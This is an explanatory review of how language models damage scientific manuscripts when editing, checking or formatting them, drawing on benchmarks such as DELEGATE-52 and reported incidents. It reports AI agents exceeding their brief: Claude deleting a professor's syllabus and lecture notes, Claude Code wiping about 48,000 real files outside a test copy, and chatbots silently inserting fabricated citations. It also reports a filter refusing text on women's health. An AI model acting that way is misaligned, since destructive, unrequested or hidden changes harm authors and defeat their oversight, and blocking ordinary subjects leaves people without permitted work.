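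Of the 4,616 paragraphs that GPT-6 Luna changed, 7% failed the program's comparison, and 25% failed at least one of the two checks. The average paper had 36 changed paragraphs, of which nine failed. In a pilot, the researchers had asked for 28 rewrites of whole papers, and none passed. Those rewrites changed hedges, altered claims of novelty or presented intentions as achievements. A whole paper fails if any of its paragraphs fails, so if a quarter of paragraphs fail, a paper with 36 changed ones would have almost no chance of passing.

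The true share of damaged paragraphs may be lower than a quarter, because GPT-6.1 Sol may have rejected some valid edits. When Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked a sample, GPT-6.1 Sol had rejected 13% of the edits that Claude accepted. GPT-6.1 Sol also missed some damage. One of the researchers looked at 30 edits that it had accepted and Claude had rejected, and judged 13 invalid.

### Cheap help for second-language authors

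Without a model, many authors would have no editor. August and colleagues cite research showing that people who speak English as a second language take 30% to 51% longer than native speakers to write a paper in English. In a survey of early-career researchers in Colombia, 59% had paid for editing, and a premium service cost nearly half of an average salary. The copyeditor in August and colleagues' study needed about four hours per manuscript. At the American rates they quote, $55 to $70 an hour, that comes to between $200 and $280, whereas the model took seconds and cost the authors nothing.

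The university's service is not equally available for every subject. In a pilot, it did not edit some of the paragraphs because its content filter blocked words related to women's health. August and colleagues also warn that the authors who gain most from the service, those less confident in English, may accept a model's suggestions uncritically, which puts them at the greatest risk from its mistakes.

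These authors may also lose more of their own voice. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) notes that non-native speakers use language models for writing more than native speakers do, and that the models steer text towards American English. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) found that fluency edits and paraphrasing removed more traces of an author's first language than lighter corrections did. Stock phrases also replace the author's own. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) recorded a ninefold rise in "important to note that" in a set of papers that language models had modified. Some authors will be glad to lose the traces of their first language, so whether this is damage depends on what the author wanted.

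### Approving each change

Authors can keep the benefits and avoid much of the harm if they review each change before accepting it. The Manubot AI Editor, by Milton Pividori and Casey Greene, works this way. Manubot is free software for writing papers on GitHub, a site where people share files and review changes to them. The editor sends a manuscript to a language model one paragraph at a time and returns the revision as a proposed change. The author sees the old and new text together and decides what to keep.

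An ordinary chatbot returns edited text without marking its changes. August and colleagues had to use Word's "compare" feature to see what U-M GPT had changed, which took about half an hour per paper. Reviewing the changes also takes work, since the model made 101 corrections in eight paragraphs. An author who has just approved dozens of harmless corrections can easily miss the one that deletes "may".

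A second model can help with the review, but it also misses changed hedges, especially in heavily edited text. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change in each of 80 short passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether each edited passage kept the meaning of the original, then judged a version in which another model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when the planted change was the only one, and 60 of 77 when the surrounding text was also reworded. The other three models also made more mistakes on the reworded versions. In one case, DeepSeek flagged the change from "often" to "always" but called it minor and approved the passage.

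Adding a short checklist to the prompt removed most of these mistakes. The checklist told the models to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim. With it, DeepSeek approved only one of 78 altered passages, and the worst of the four models, Gemma 4 31B, went from approving 61 of 77 to approving 19 of 80. The checklist can also make a model too strict. GLM 5.3 Flash, for example, rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed. Kaliutau did not test correct paraphrases, so it is unknown how many good copyedits such a check would reject.

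## Errors missed and errors imagined when a model only reports problems

A tool can also list suspected errors for the author to check, without changing the manuscript. It might report that the abstract and the results give different sample sizes, or that two labels in a table are swapped. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One confirmed that a model had caught a physiologically impossible heart rate, which appeared because the authors had listed some numbers in the wrong order.

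A report can damage the text only through what the author does with it. The author may take a short list of errors as proof that the rest is sound, or change something correct because it was listed as an error.

### From a PDF to a list of suspected errors

Some false reports begin when the tool converts the PDF to text. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on GPT-5 and looked at why it raised false alarms. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root sign, so a correct rate of 1/√n reached the model as 1/n. In another, it lost the indentation that showed which "if" an "else" belonged to. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes agents that write papers and check each other's work, reports that line-break hyphens and ligatures (joined letters such as "fi") made exact quotations look wrong. An author can avoid most of these problems by uploading the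 Word or LaTeX file instead of the PDF.

Figures are harder for models to read than text. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on 145 verified errors. Both models found fewer errors when they received the figures along with the text, and neither found any reversed trends.

The next step is to divide up the paper, because even when the whole paper fits into one request, a single answer leaves little room for working through every proof. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, PAT, in which one agent splits the paper into segments by theme and gives the densest ones more computing time. Other agents check one segment each, with access to the full paper, and a final agent merges their reports.

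OpenAIReview, an open-source tool, instead goes through the paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims. It can therefore detect a symbol that contradicts a definition from several sections earlier, if the summary includes that definition. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 detected 72% of seeded errors with OpenAIReview, up from 60% with a single request.

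The model often proposes errors by comparing the paper with what it would predict. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a paper for using the letter Z for a vector of probabilities, although the paper had defined Z precisely. Most authors use that letter for something else. In a chemistry paper, OpenAI's o3 reported a contradiction between two concentrations of an acid, 0.2 M and 0.006–0.016 M, but the first was the concentration before mixing and the second was that in the final mixture.

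When information is missing, the model has no text to flag. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. Every system he tested missed seven of the errors, all of them deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had measured anything else.

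Most tools end with a filter. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-5 recheck its own list and remove false reports. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a filter for review comments that estimates whether the reviewed paper refutes a comment's premise, such as that the paper never summarises its findings. This filter is only a partial safeguard, because a person who read the three comments it scored as most suspicious on each paper would find a false one in only 40% of the papers that had false comments.

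Running code is a more reliable way to check arithmetic and algebra, but an agent may not do it. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a set of astrophysics papers and the tools to run calculations. When they asked for a referee report in one sentence, it read each paper and replied without running a script. When they gave it detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts, and its detection rate rose from 29% to 61%. Both versions used Claude Opus 4.7.

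### How many errors the tools find

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) presented SPOT, the oldest of the main tests, in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. They gathered errors in published papers and preprints from retraction notices and from comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss flaws in papers. They kept only the errors that the papers' own authors had admitted, which left 91 errors in 83 papers.

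Later tests mostly use seeded errors. These are quicker to make, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a model cannot find them by searching online, as it could find a public retraction notice. Bianchi and colleagues put 90 errors into copies of five of their own papers. Zubeldia and colleagues put 357 into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning.

| Test | Best tool tested | Errors found | Verdict on its reports |
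|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | o3 | 21% of 91 known errors | 6% right |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 checker | 60% of 90 seeded errors | 83% right |
| Nguyen and colleagues | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% of seeded errors | not measured |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71 of 100 seeded errors | not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% of 177 seeded errors | 3% clearly false |
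| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% of 180 seeded errors | 13% clearly false |

Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, combines models from three companies with code, computer algebra and a step that reads the cited papers.

The rise from 21% to around 75% overstates the progress, because the two figures come from different sets of errors. More than a quarter of SPOT's errors were duplicated images, and o3 found none of them. Litvak had to make his planted errors harder because the models found the first, basic set too easily. A detection rate therefore depends partly on how hard the experimenter made the errors to find.

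Jayaram and colleagues' re-run of SPOT has a similar problem. They used only the 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them in a single request and 90% as part of PAT. They compared these figures with the original best score of 21%, but that score covers all 91 errors. On equation and proof errors alone, o3 had already found 63% at least once in four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, which the original scoring did not.

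The share of errors found depends heavily on the model and the wording of the request. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions tripled Gemini's rate but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. The best systems also found well over half of the subtle errors, such as a number in the abstract that differs from the results in the second decimal place.

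Different models miss different errors. Litvak's systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, while the best one alone found 71. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Pooling the systems' reports also combines their false reports, which Litvak did not count.

### When the answer key is incomplete

Son and colleagues counted a report as correct if it matched one of their 91 listed errors and as false otherwise. This is fair only if the list contains every error in the papers, but it contains only those that somebody noticed and the authors then admitted, about 1.1 per paper.

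Bianchi and colleagues' checker made 316 reports on 60 published papers. The researchers checked each report and confirmed 263, or 83%. An answer key like SPOT's, with 1.1 errors per paper, would have listed about 66 errors. Even if the checker had found all 66, its measured precision would have been only about 21%.

For the models of early 2025, the low scores were probably accurate. Specialists in mathematics and materials science examined some of the unlisted reports from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one was a real error: a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres, a factor of 10,000. But this kind of scoring penalizes a tool more as it gets better at finding errors that nobody has noticed.

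Seeding errors does not solve the problem, because the original papers have errors of their own. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers. Besides the 71 planted errors it found, nobody knows how many of the comments were right. (Estimating the errors that no one has found needs a different method, which belongs to auditing.)

Someone therefore has to judge each report, and the tests differ in who does it. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, the researchers who had built the checker judged its reports, and they could read its reasoning before deciding. They also drew the 60 papers from those where the checker had reported a potentially serious error, so its precision may differ on other papers.

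Zubeldia and colleagues ran each system on unaltered papers and judged its reports with software, using panels of models for most reports, Python for numbers and computer algebra for equations. Their "false-positive rate", meaning the share of reports that are clearly false, was below 10% for most systems. It was much higher for reports about mathematics, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. However, the judge for those reports was the mathematics module of Skepthical, one of the systems being compared.

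In mathematics, a tool can show that a theorem is false by producing a counterexample, a case the theorem covers but for which it fails, and anyone with the training can check it. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study by MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, in which GPT-6.1 Sol looked for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 preprints. It found them for almost two thirds of the papers, but only 6% of papers had a major error. In 30% the error was simple to repair, and in 28% only the literal wording failed and the intended meaning was clear, so a correct report can still be of little use to the author.

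Of 137 papers from August and September 2026, only two (1.5%) were found to have a major error. One likely explanation is that more authors now check their papers with a model before posting. Another is that more of these papers are partly AI-written, and a model may have trouble finding errors in an argument that a model wrote.

### Checking every manuscript, and the cost of false reports

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a professor of psychological methods at the University of Amsterdam, argues in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Academics Should Use AI for Writing* that authors should run such a check on everything they submit. He dislikes letting AI write, and he finished two chapters on Bayesian statistics, about 40 pages, without it. He then gave them to ChatGPT Pro, which worked for 25 minutes and returned comments on each paragraph, graded by severity. It was right about the great majority of the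 mistakes it flagged. When he corrected them and asked again, it returned many more comments, most of them also right.

He concludes that models now catch many errors so easily that it is "arguably unethical" to give reviewers and readers a manuscript without first checking it this way. He limits the argument to feedback on a finished text and suspects that free versions would do much worse.

Other authors report similar experiences. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his field. It flagged a mistake in five, all of them real, including one in a paper of his own. Jayaram and colleagues offered PAT to authors before the deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Of the survey respondents, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said it had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour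 to fix. Bianchi and colleagues' checker costs less than 50 cents per paper.

The larger burden is on the author's time. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's papers, or about 51 per paper. At two minutes per comment, an author would need about an hour and three quarters to read and check the comments on one paper. Only 56% of the STOC authors and 65% of the ICML authors said PAT's feedback was mostly or entirely factual, yet more than 90% of each group found it helpful. On OpenAIReview's public site, about 41% of users' votes on comments were negative, and users usually complained that reports were false or trivial.

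A suggested correction can be wrong even when the error is real. Bianchi and colleagues' checker offered fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 50 of those fixes were wrong or inadequate. The paper's abstract says that the checker can correct 75.8% of the mistakes it identifies, but that figure is the share of its suggested fixes that were right. It offered a correct fix for only 65% of the confirmed mistakes.

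These drawbacks only slightly weaken Wagenmakers's argument as it applies to authors, who know what they meant and can dismiss most false reports quickly. But he is an expert writing on his own subject, and a student might find this harder. The standard implied by his word "unethical" is also harder to meet for authors who can't pay for the better models, and he had not tested the free ones.

Editors are in a weaker position because they often can't tell whether a report is right without asking the author or a specialist. At the rate in Bianchi and colleagues' sample, a journal with 1,000 submissions would receive almost 900 false reports. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* gives a false alarm rate of around 10% for the Black Spatula Project, which looks for errors in research papers, and notes that experts still need to check what such tools find. A false report about a paper that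 is already public can also harm someone's reputation, a concern researchers raise in Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers*. Jayaram and colleagues avoided both problems in their trials by sending PAT's reports only to the authors, before submission.

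## What happens to a long document over many edits

A manuscript usually goes through an editing tool more than once. An author might ask for a proofread, then a shorter discussion, then a new reference style, then another proofread before submission. If the tool introduces an error while shortening the discussion, the next edit starts from the damaged version.

The way an agent saves its changes determines how much text each request puts at risk. Some agents rewrite the whole file even to correct one citation, so they have to copy nearly all of it exactly, which is about 10,000 tokens for a 7,500-word manuscript. Other agents submit a patch that replaces only one specified passage. A bad patch can ruin that passage, but not the text around it.

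*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a sentence in a paper's results cites a work that doesn't exist. Rewriting the whole block restores the right citation but also changes the number of encoder layers given in the methods from 12 to 16. A one-line patch restores the citation and changes nothing else. Both versions produce a normal PDF, so the author gets no warning that the number of layers has changed.

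Rewriting a file can also erase a co-author's work. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RevGuard*, describe an agent that reads a paper to change its title. Meanwhile, a co-author edits another part of the file. The agent then saves the text it read earlier with the new title, overwriting the co-author's edits.

*Reviser* (2026) compared the two methods in very small models, with 100 million and 300 million parameters. On a mix of editing tasks, the model that wrote only its changes produced exactly the expected text about twice as often as the model that rewrote everything. The rewriting model tended to change wording that should have stayed, although it was better at correcting grammar.

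### How the round-trip test works

The main test of accumulated damage is DELEGATE-52, which Laban, Schnabel and Neville built at Microsoft Research and describe in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026). It uses real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. Most documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

Testing an editor normally requires a correct version of each edited document, which is expensive to prepare. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only edits that another edit can undo. To take an invented example, suppose a manuscript has 40 references in alphabetical order:

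1. The model receives the list and an instruction to split it into three files by topic.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives the three files and an instruction to merge them into one alphabetical list.
3. A program compares the merged list with the original.

A perfect model returns the original list. If the model leaves a reference out of all three files, the merged list has 39 entries. If it copies 2018 as 2016, the merged list has the wrong year.

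The comparison program first breaks each document into parts, so that harmless differences don't lower the score. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg leaves the score unchanged, but changing it to 800 g lowers it.

The score measures only how well the content survives. A model could sort the references into topics that make no sense and still get a perfect score, as long as it put them back together. Laban and colleagues found that the model carried out only part of the instruction in about a sixth of the steps they examined. A partial edit is easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

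To imitate a long job, the researchers ran ten round trips in a row on each document, or 20 interactions. They rotated through the five to ten pairs of edits written for that document. The model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it didn't need, as often happens when an agent works in a folder.

### How much the models kept

All 19 models damaged the documents, and on average they lost about half the content after 20 interactions. The table shows six of the models. A large failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

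| Model | Kept after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 74.9% | 66.0% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The top three models lost about 25% on average. Python code was the only kind of document that most of the models preserved almost perfectly, with a score of at least 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields.

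Across the 19 models, large failures accounted for 81% to 97% of the damage to documents. Counting every fall in the score, Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs lost an average of 22 points, 19 in large failures and about three in smaller errors. Only 38% of its runs had a large failure, so those runs lost about 50 points each in this way. Gemini's average score after 20 interactions was close to the 82% (0.99 to the 20th power) that a document would keep if every interaction destroyed 1% of what remained, but its losses were not steady.

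A short trial of a tool can therefore mislead an author. More than 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs got through the first round trip without a large failure. Early scores are also a poor guide to how models will compare later. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two interactions, but after 20 interactions, GPT-5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64%.

Editing can damage a document by deleting content or by corrupting it, so that it is present but wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements before and after editing. Suppose a list of 40 references comes back with 38 entries and a score of 80%. The two missing entries are 5% of the list, so deletion accounts for 5 points of the 20-point loss and corruption for the other 15.

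Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for the two weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models' damage is therefore harder to notice, because a reference list with wrong details can still have the right length and number of entries.

### What made the damage worse

Longer documents lost more of their content. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on documents of six lengths, without the unneeded files. After 20 interactions, it kept 91.4% of the content in 1,000-token documents and 59.9% in 10,000-token documents, which are roughly as long as a journal article. The documents were lists of entries, such as calendars and playlists, because lists are easy to shorten. Only five documents of each length were tested, so one large failure could move an average by several points. The trend is still clear, since the score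 after 20 interactions fell with each increase in length.

Varied requests did more harm than repeated ones. GPT-5.4 kept 87% when it repeated the same edit and its inverse ten times, but 67% on the same documents when the edits varied. A manuscript usually gets varied requests. The damage also continued past 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4 kept less than 60% after 100.

Removing the unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. An author can get some of this benefit by giving the agent only the files it has to edit.

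Four GPT models did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them a basic harness, software that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. After 20 interactions, they scored an average of about 6 points lower than when they returned the edited text directly. The gap was 3 points for GPT-5.4 and 9 for GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest that working through tools gave the models two to five times as much text to read, which makes errors more likely.

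### Whether the result applies to proofreading

In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, Simon Willison objects to the paper's result on tool use. An agent that reads a file and then writes it all back still passes the whole text through the model, which he calls "round-tripping with an extra step". The harness had no command for replacing a specific passage, though he concedes that the better models may have used Python to do this.

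The paper's figures partly support him. GPT-5.4 made 45% of its edits by running code, compared with 10% for GPT-4.1, and it lost less from using tools. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that running code was the reason. The experiment shows that a basic harness is not enough, but it leaves open how well an agent with proper editing commands would do.

*A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) suggests that the harness can greatly affect results. It compared three set-ups for converting legislative documents into XML, a format that labels each part of a text. Scores varied most with a single agent that kept all its intermediate work in one long context. Only a pipeline of several agents, with saved checkpoints between them, eliminated the low-scoring runs. These findings may not apply to repeated editing, which is a different task from conversion.

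The edits in DELEGATE-52 are also much heavier than proofreading, since they split, merge, sort and convert documents, while a proofreader changes a few characters in a sentence. The test excludes requests such as "improve the writing style" because no instruction can undo them exactly. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, splitting and merging went worse than average and local changes to text went better, but the correlations were very weak (−0.08 and +0.07).

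A proofread manuscript should therefore lose far less than a quarter of its content. The benchmark is more relevant to tasks such as reordering sections, moving material into a supplement or converting a Word file to LaTeX. GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse on ordinary prose than on repetitive, structured text, and a manuscript is mostly prose.

Microsoft later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It calls the benchmark a stress test and gives the loss for strong models as 19% to 34%, with less than 1% for Python. It says the score doesn't measure whether a model completed the task or satisfied the user. It also argues that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, but doesn't give measurements of the reduction.

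Newer models probably do better. In the test, the share kept rose from 15% with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 72% with GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Nobody appears to have published a re-run with the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5, so the size of any further improvement is unknown. *DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark of agents that edit files in their original formats, still found that performance fell substantially when tasks required agents to track many steps or preserve a document's structure.

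### Small patches

A patch has to identify the passage it replaces, usually by giving line numbers or quoting the old text. *SWE-Tester* (2026), a study of code editing, notes that models often get line numbers wrong. Quoting the old text, as in search and replace, fails when that text occurs more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted 97 correct edits into search-and-replace patches, and 11 failed, all for this reason. In a manuscript, a short phrase such as "the control group" could appear 30 times. A well-designed tool rejects an ambiguous patch and makes the agent quote more of the surrounding text.

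Patches can also leave a document inconsistent. If an agent changes "participants" to "patients" in the methods, the abstract may still use "participants". *LEDGER* (2026) describes an agent that looks up the passages related to each edit instead of reading or rewriting the whole document. The agent scored 76% on a measure of consistency, compared with 56% for the baseline, and used up to 85% fewer tokens than regenerating the document.

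Yang tested patches with a current model, Qwen3.7-plus, on 24 very short articles. Each article had eight versions, each with a different fault, such as an invented citation or a wrong number. The model had to submit one patch of at most 40 lines. The software accepted the patch only if the file still compiled, every citation was in the bibliography or the previous version, and every result was in the experiment's log. Otherwise, it kept the old file.

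The software accepted the model's patch in 144 of 192 attempts. In the other 48, the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format didn't allow. When a patch is rejected in Yang's product, the tool rewrites the whole section, which brings back the original risk. After a change to the prompt, the software accepted all 192 patches, and 85% of them fully removed the fault.

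No accepted patch contained an invented citation or a number missing from the log, but eight of the first 144 did not preserve the unrelated sentence about the encoder's 12 layers. The number check only looks for each number in the log, so it would miss a patch that swapped the accuracies of two methods. Yang did not have a live model rewrite whole sections for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage patches prevent.

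### Locked passages

Locking a passage means software refuses any edit that changes it. Chen and colleagues put such locks into a "contract" that a model writes before editing starts. For a change of title, the contract might allow edits to at most two lines of one file. It also lists text that must stay exactly the same, such as the author's name and the labels of two sections. The agent can't loosen the contract once it starts editing. If somebody else changes the file during the edit, the agent has to start again from the new version or give up.

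The researchers tested this on LaTeX documents with three small models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each of the 30 tasks, they planted a fault in the agent's edit or in the file while the agent was working. The table shows how many tasks succeeded and how many planted faults ended up in the saved document.

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
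| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch without checks | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Contract written by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Small patches alone were therefore not a sufficient safeguard, and neither was Git, the version-control software programmers use to combine their changes. Git merged 176 of 180 edits without a conflict but let through 123 planted faults, because it checks only whether two sets of changes overlap.

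The zeros for the contracts are weaker evidence than they look, because the planted faults were of the kinds the contracts were designed to stop, such as a deleted citation or a change to the wrong file. A contract wouldn't stop an agent from deleting "may" in a sentence it had permission to edit. Contracts can also be too strict. In a separate test, the researchers wrote the strictest workable contracts themselves, and the agents completed 44 of 48 tasks, compared with 46 under contracts written by a model. The difference could be chance, but in at least one case the agent undid its edit because the contract was too strict.

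### Comparing every pass with the original

The remaining safeguard is to compare the file after each pass with an earlier version. This should be the last version the author approved, because a comparison with an unchecked version would miss any damage already in it. A program can extract the numbers, citations, equations and quotations from both versions and list the differences. It is better suited to this than a second model, since model judges often miss such damage. The author still has to read the changes to the rest of the text.

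No one has measured the effect of this check over many edits, but the DELEGATE-52 figures give a rough upper limit on its benefit. GPT-5.4's runs lost an average of 33 points, counting every fall in the score, and large failures accounted for 26 of them. If the check caught every large failure and a second attempt always succeeded, the loss would shrink to about 6 points. Some second attempts would fail, so the real benefit would be smaller.

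The comparison also needs an original that the agent can't change. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that in November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages. Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't access.

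Telling an agent to work on a copy does not guarantee that the original is safe. Cross also describes a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code was told to change only a test copy of a project. A Windows folder link made it misread where the copy ended, and it deleted about 48,000 of the real files in 103 seconds.

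## How reference lists go wrong when a model formats or repairs them

When a model edits prose, it can copy most of its output from the manuscript, but a reference list often has less to copy. If an entry lacks page numbers or consists only of an identifier, the model has to look up the missing details or generate them from memory. Generated details look just like real ones, so the author can't tell them apart by reading the finished list.

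A PubMed ID gives no hint of a paper's authors, title or year, so a model without access to PubMed will get the reference right only if it has memorized that number together with that paper. Authors often don't check the result. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied and pasted BibTeX entries without checking them.

### Converting, checking and polishing: three cases

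The journal *PNAS* published a commentary on the aging brain in September 2025 and retracted it on July 6, 2026, after its editors noticed citations that they could not verify. The authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn the PubMed IDs of their sources into formatted references, and they did not check the output before submitting. PubMed itself would have returned the correct record for each ID. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, a Chinese report on the retraction notice, write that the commentary had more than ten references, most of which do not appear in public databases. The authors had also made a figure with generative AI, against the journal's rules.

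Two authors apparently wanted ChatGPT only to check the references in their article, which appeared in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* in November 2025 and criticised PubPeer as open to misuse. According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025), five of the article's 17 references do not seem to exist, and three others have wrong DOIs or links. One reference credits Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with a *Nature* article he did not write.

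Mohammad Abdollahi, the article's last author and the journal's editor-in-chief, said the two had used ChatGPT "to make sure there are no problems or mistakes in the references", and that this had "caused issues". It is unclear from his remark whether ChatGPT added the false references or failed to notice them. The journal had still not updated the article a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

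Maxim Topaz, who leads a healthcare AI team at Columbia University, asked a chatbot to polish a commentary. A few weeks after he submitted it, the journal queried a reference that the chatbot had fabricated and inserted without telling him. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Bove (2026) in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had deliberately checked every citation and still missed this one. The incident led him to audit published papers for fabricated references. A program that compared the reference list before and after the polish would have shown the extra entry.

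All three accounts rely on what the authors said afterwards. But none of these authors describes asking for new sources, so fabricated references can enter a manuscript even without such a request.

### Which details fail most

Two studies from April 2026 scored references field by field. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models list references from memory on 50 computer science topics. They compared each field with OpenAlex and had another model recheck doubtful cases on the web.

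Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested a task closer to formatting. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a BibTeX entry for each. All three models could search the web.

The table shows the share of fields that were correct. The figures for memory are the lowest and highest among the nine models when each request asked for 15 references.

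| Field | From memory | With web search | With web search, papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3.4–13.3% | 91.1% | 79.8% |
| Title | 10.9–40.2% | 80.6% | 71.6% |
| Venue | 12.5–38.6% | 87.6% | 67.0% |
| Year | 21.5–40.6% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| DOI | 6.4–53.5% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | not tested | 72.0% | 59.3% |
| Pages | not tested | 77.5% | 41.4% |

The author field scores lowest in the first study and highest in the second, mainly because of how it was scored. Rao and Callison-Burch counted the field as correct if it had the first author's surname, which was already in the prompt. When they required every surname, the score fell from about 91% to 79.6%, below the scores for venue and year. In a third of the entries that failed the stricter test, the model had the right paper but had left out co-authors.

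Qwen2.5-32B got 53.5% of its DOIs right but only 40.2% of its titles. Chen and colleagues' program looked up the DOI first, so some of the DOIs it counted as right may belong to a different paper from the one in the title.

The models recalled references less accurately when asked for more of them at once. One version of Qwen3-30B got 57% of titles right when it listed five references and 33% when it listed 15. The first two references in a list were usually the most accurate. Citation style made almost no difference. Across eight styles, including APA and Vancouver, the error rate for any field varied by less than four percentage points.

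Web search helps a great deal, but only 50.9% of the entries in Rao and Callison-Burch's test were right in every field. The models did much worse on recent papers. For page numbers, accuracy fell from 93% on famous older papers to 41% on recent ones. The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so the problem seems to be how they use what they find.

Most of the errors were omissions. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing and 1.8% had invented values. Page numbers were the bibliographic detail most likely to be invented. An author reading the list can see that a page range is missing, but not that it is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that checking the authors, venue and year is enough to reveal that a model has described the wrong paper. That check would still miss many faulty entries, because about two thirds of those had only one or two bad fields.

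### Fourteen kinds of faulty reference

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, defines 14 types of faulty reference and ranks them by how much work it takes a person to detect them. The table regroups the types by whether the entry is based on a real work. The last column shows the paper's classification of 72 real cases from three earlier investigations.

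| What is wrong | HALLMARK types | Example | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated references** | | | |
| Everything | 1 | Marlow and Itoh (2021), from the sample passage | 40 |
| The title, under real authors' names | 1 | The *Nature* article credited to Oransky | 8 |
| Title and authors, with a real DOI | 1 | An invented paper whose DOI opens a different one | 2 |
| **Corrupted references** | | | |
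| Authors (placeholders, swapped or dropped names) | 3 | "John Doe and Jane Smith" | 3 |
| One or two words of the title | 1 | "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Need" | 5 |
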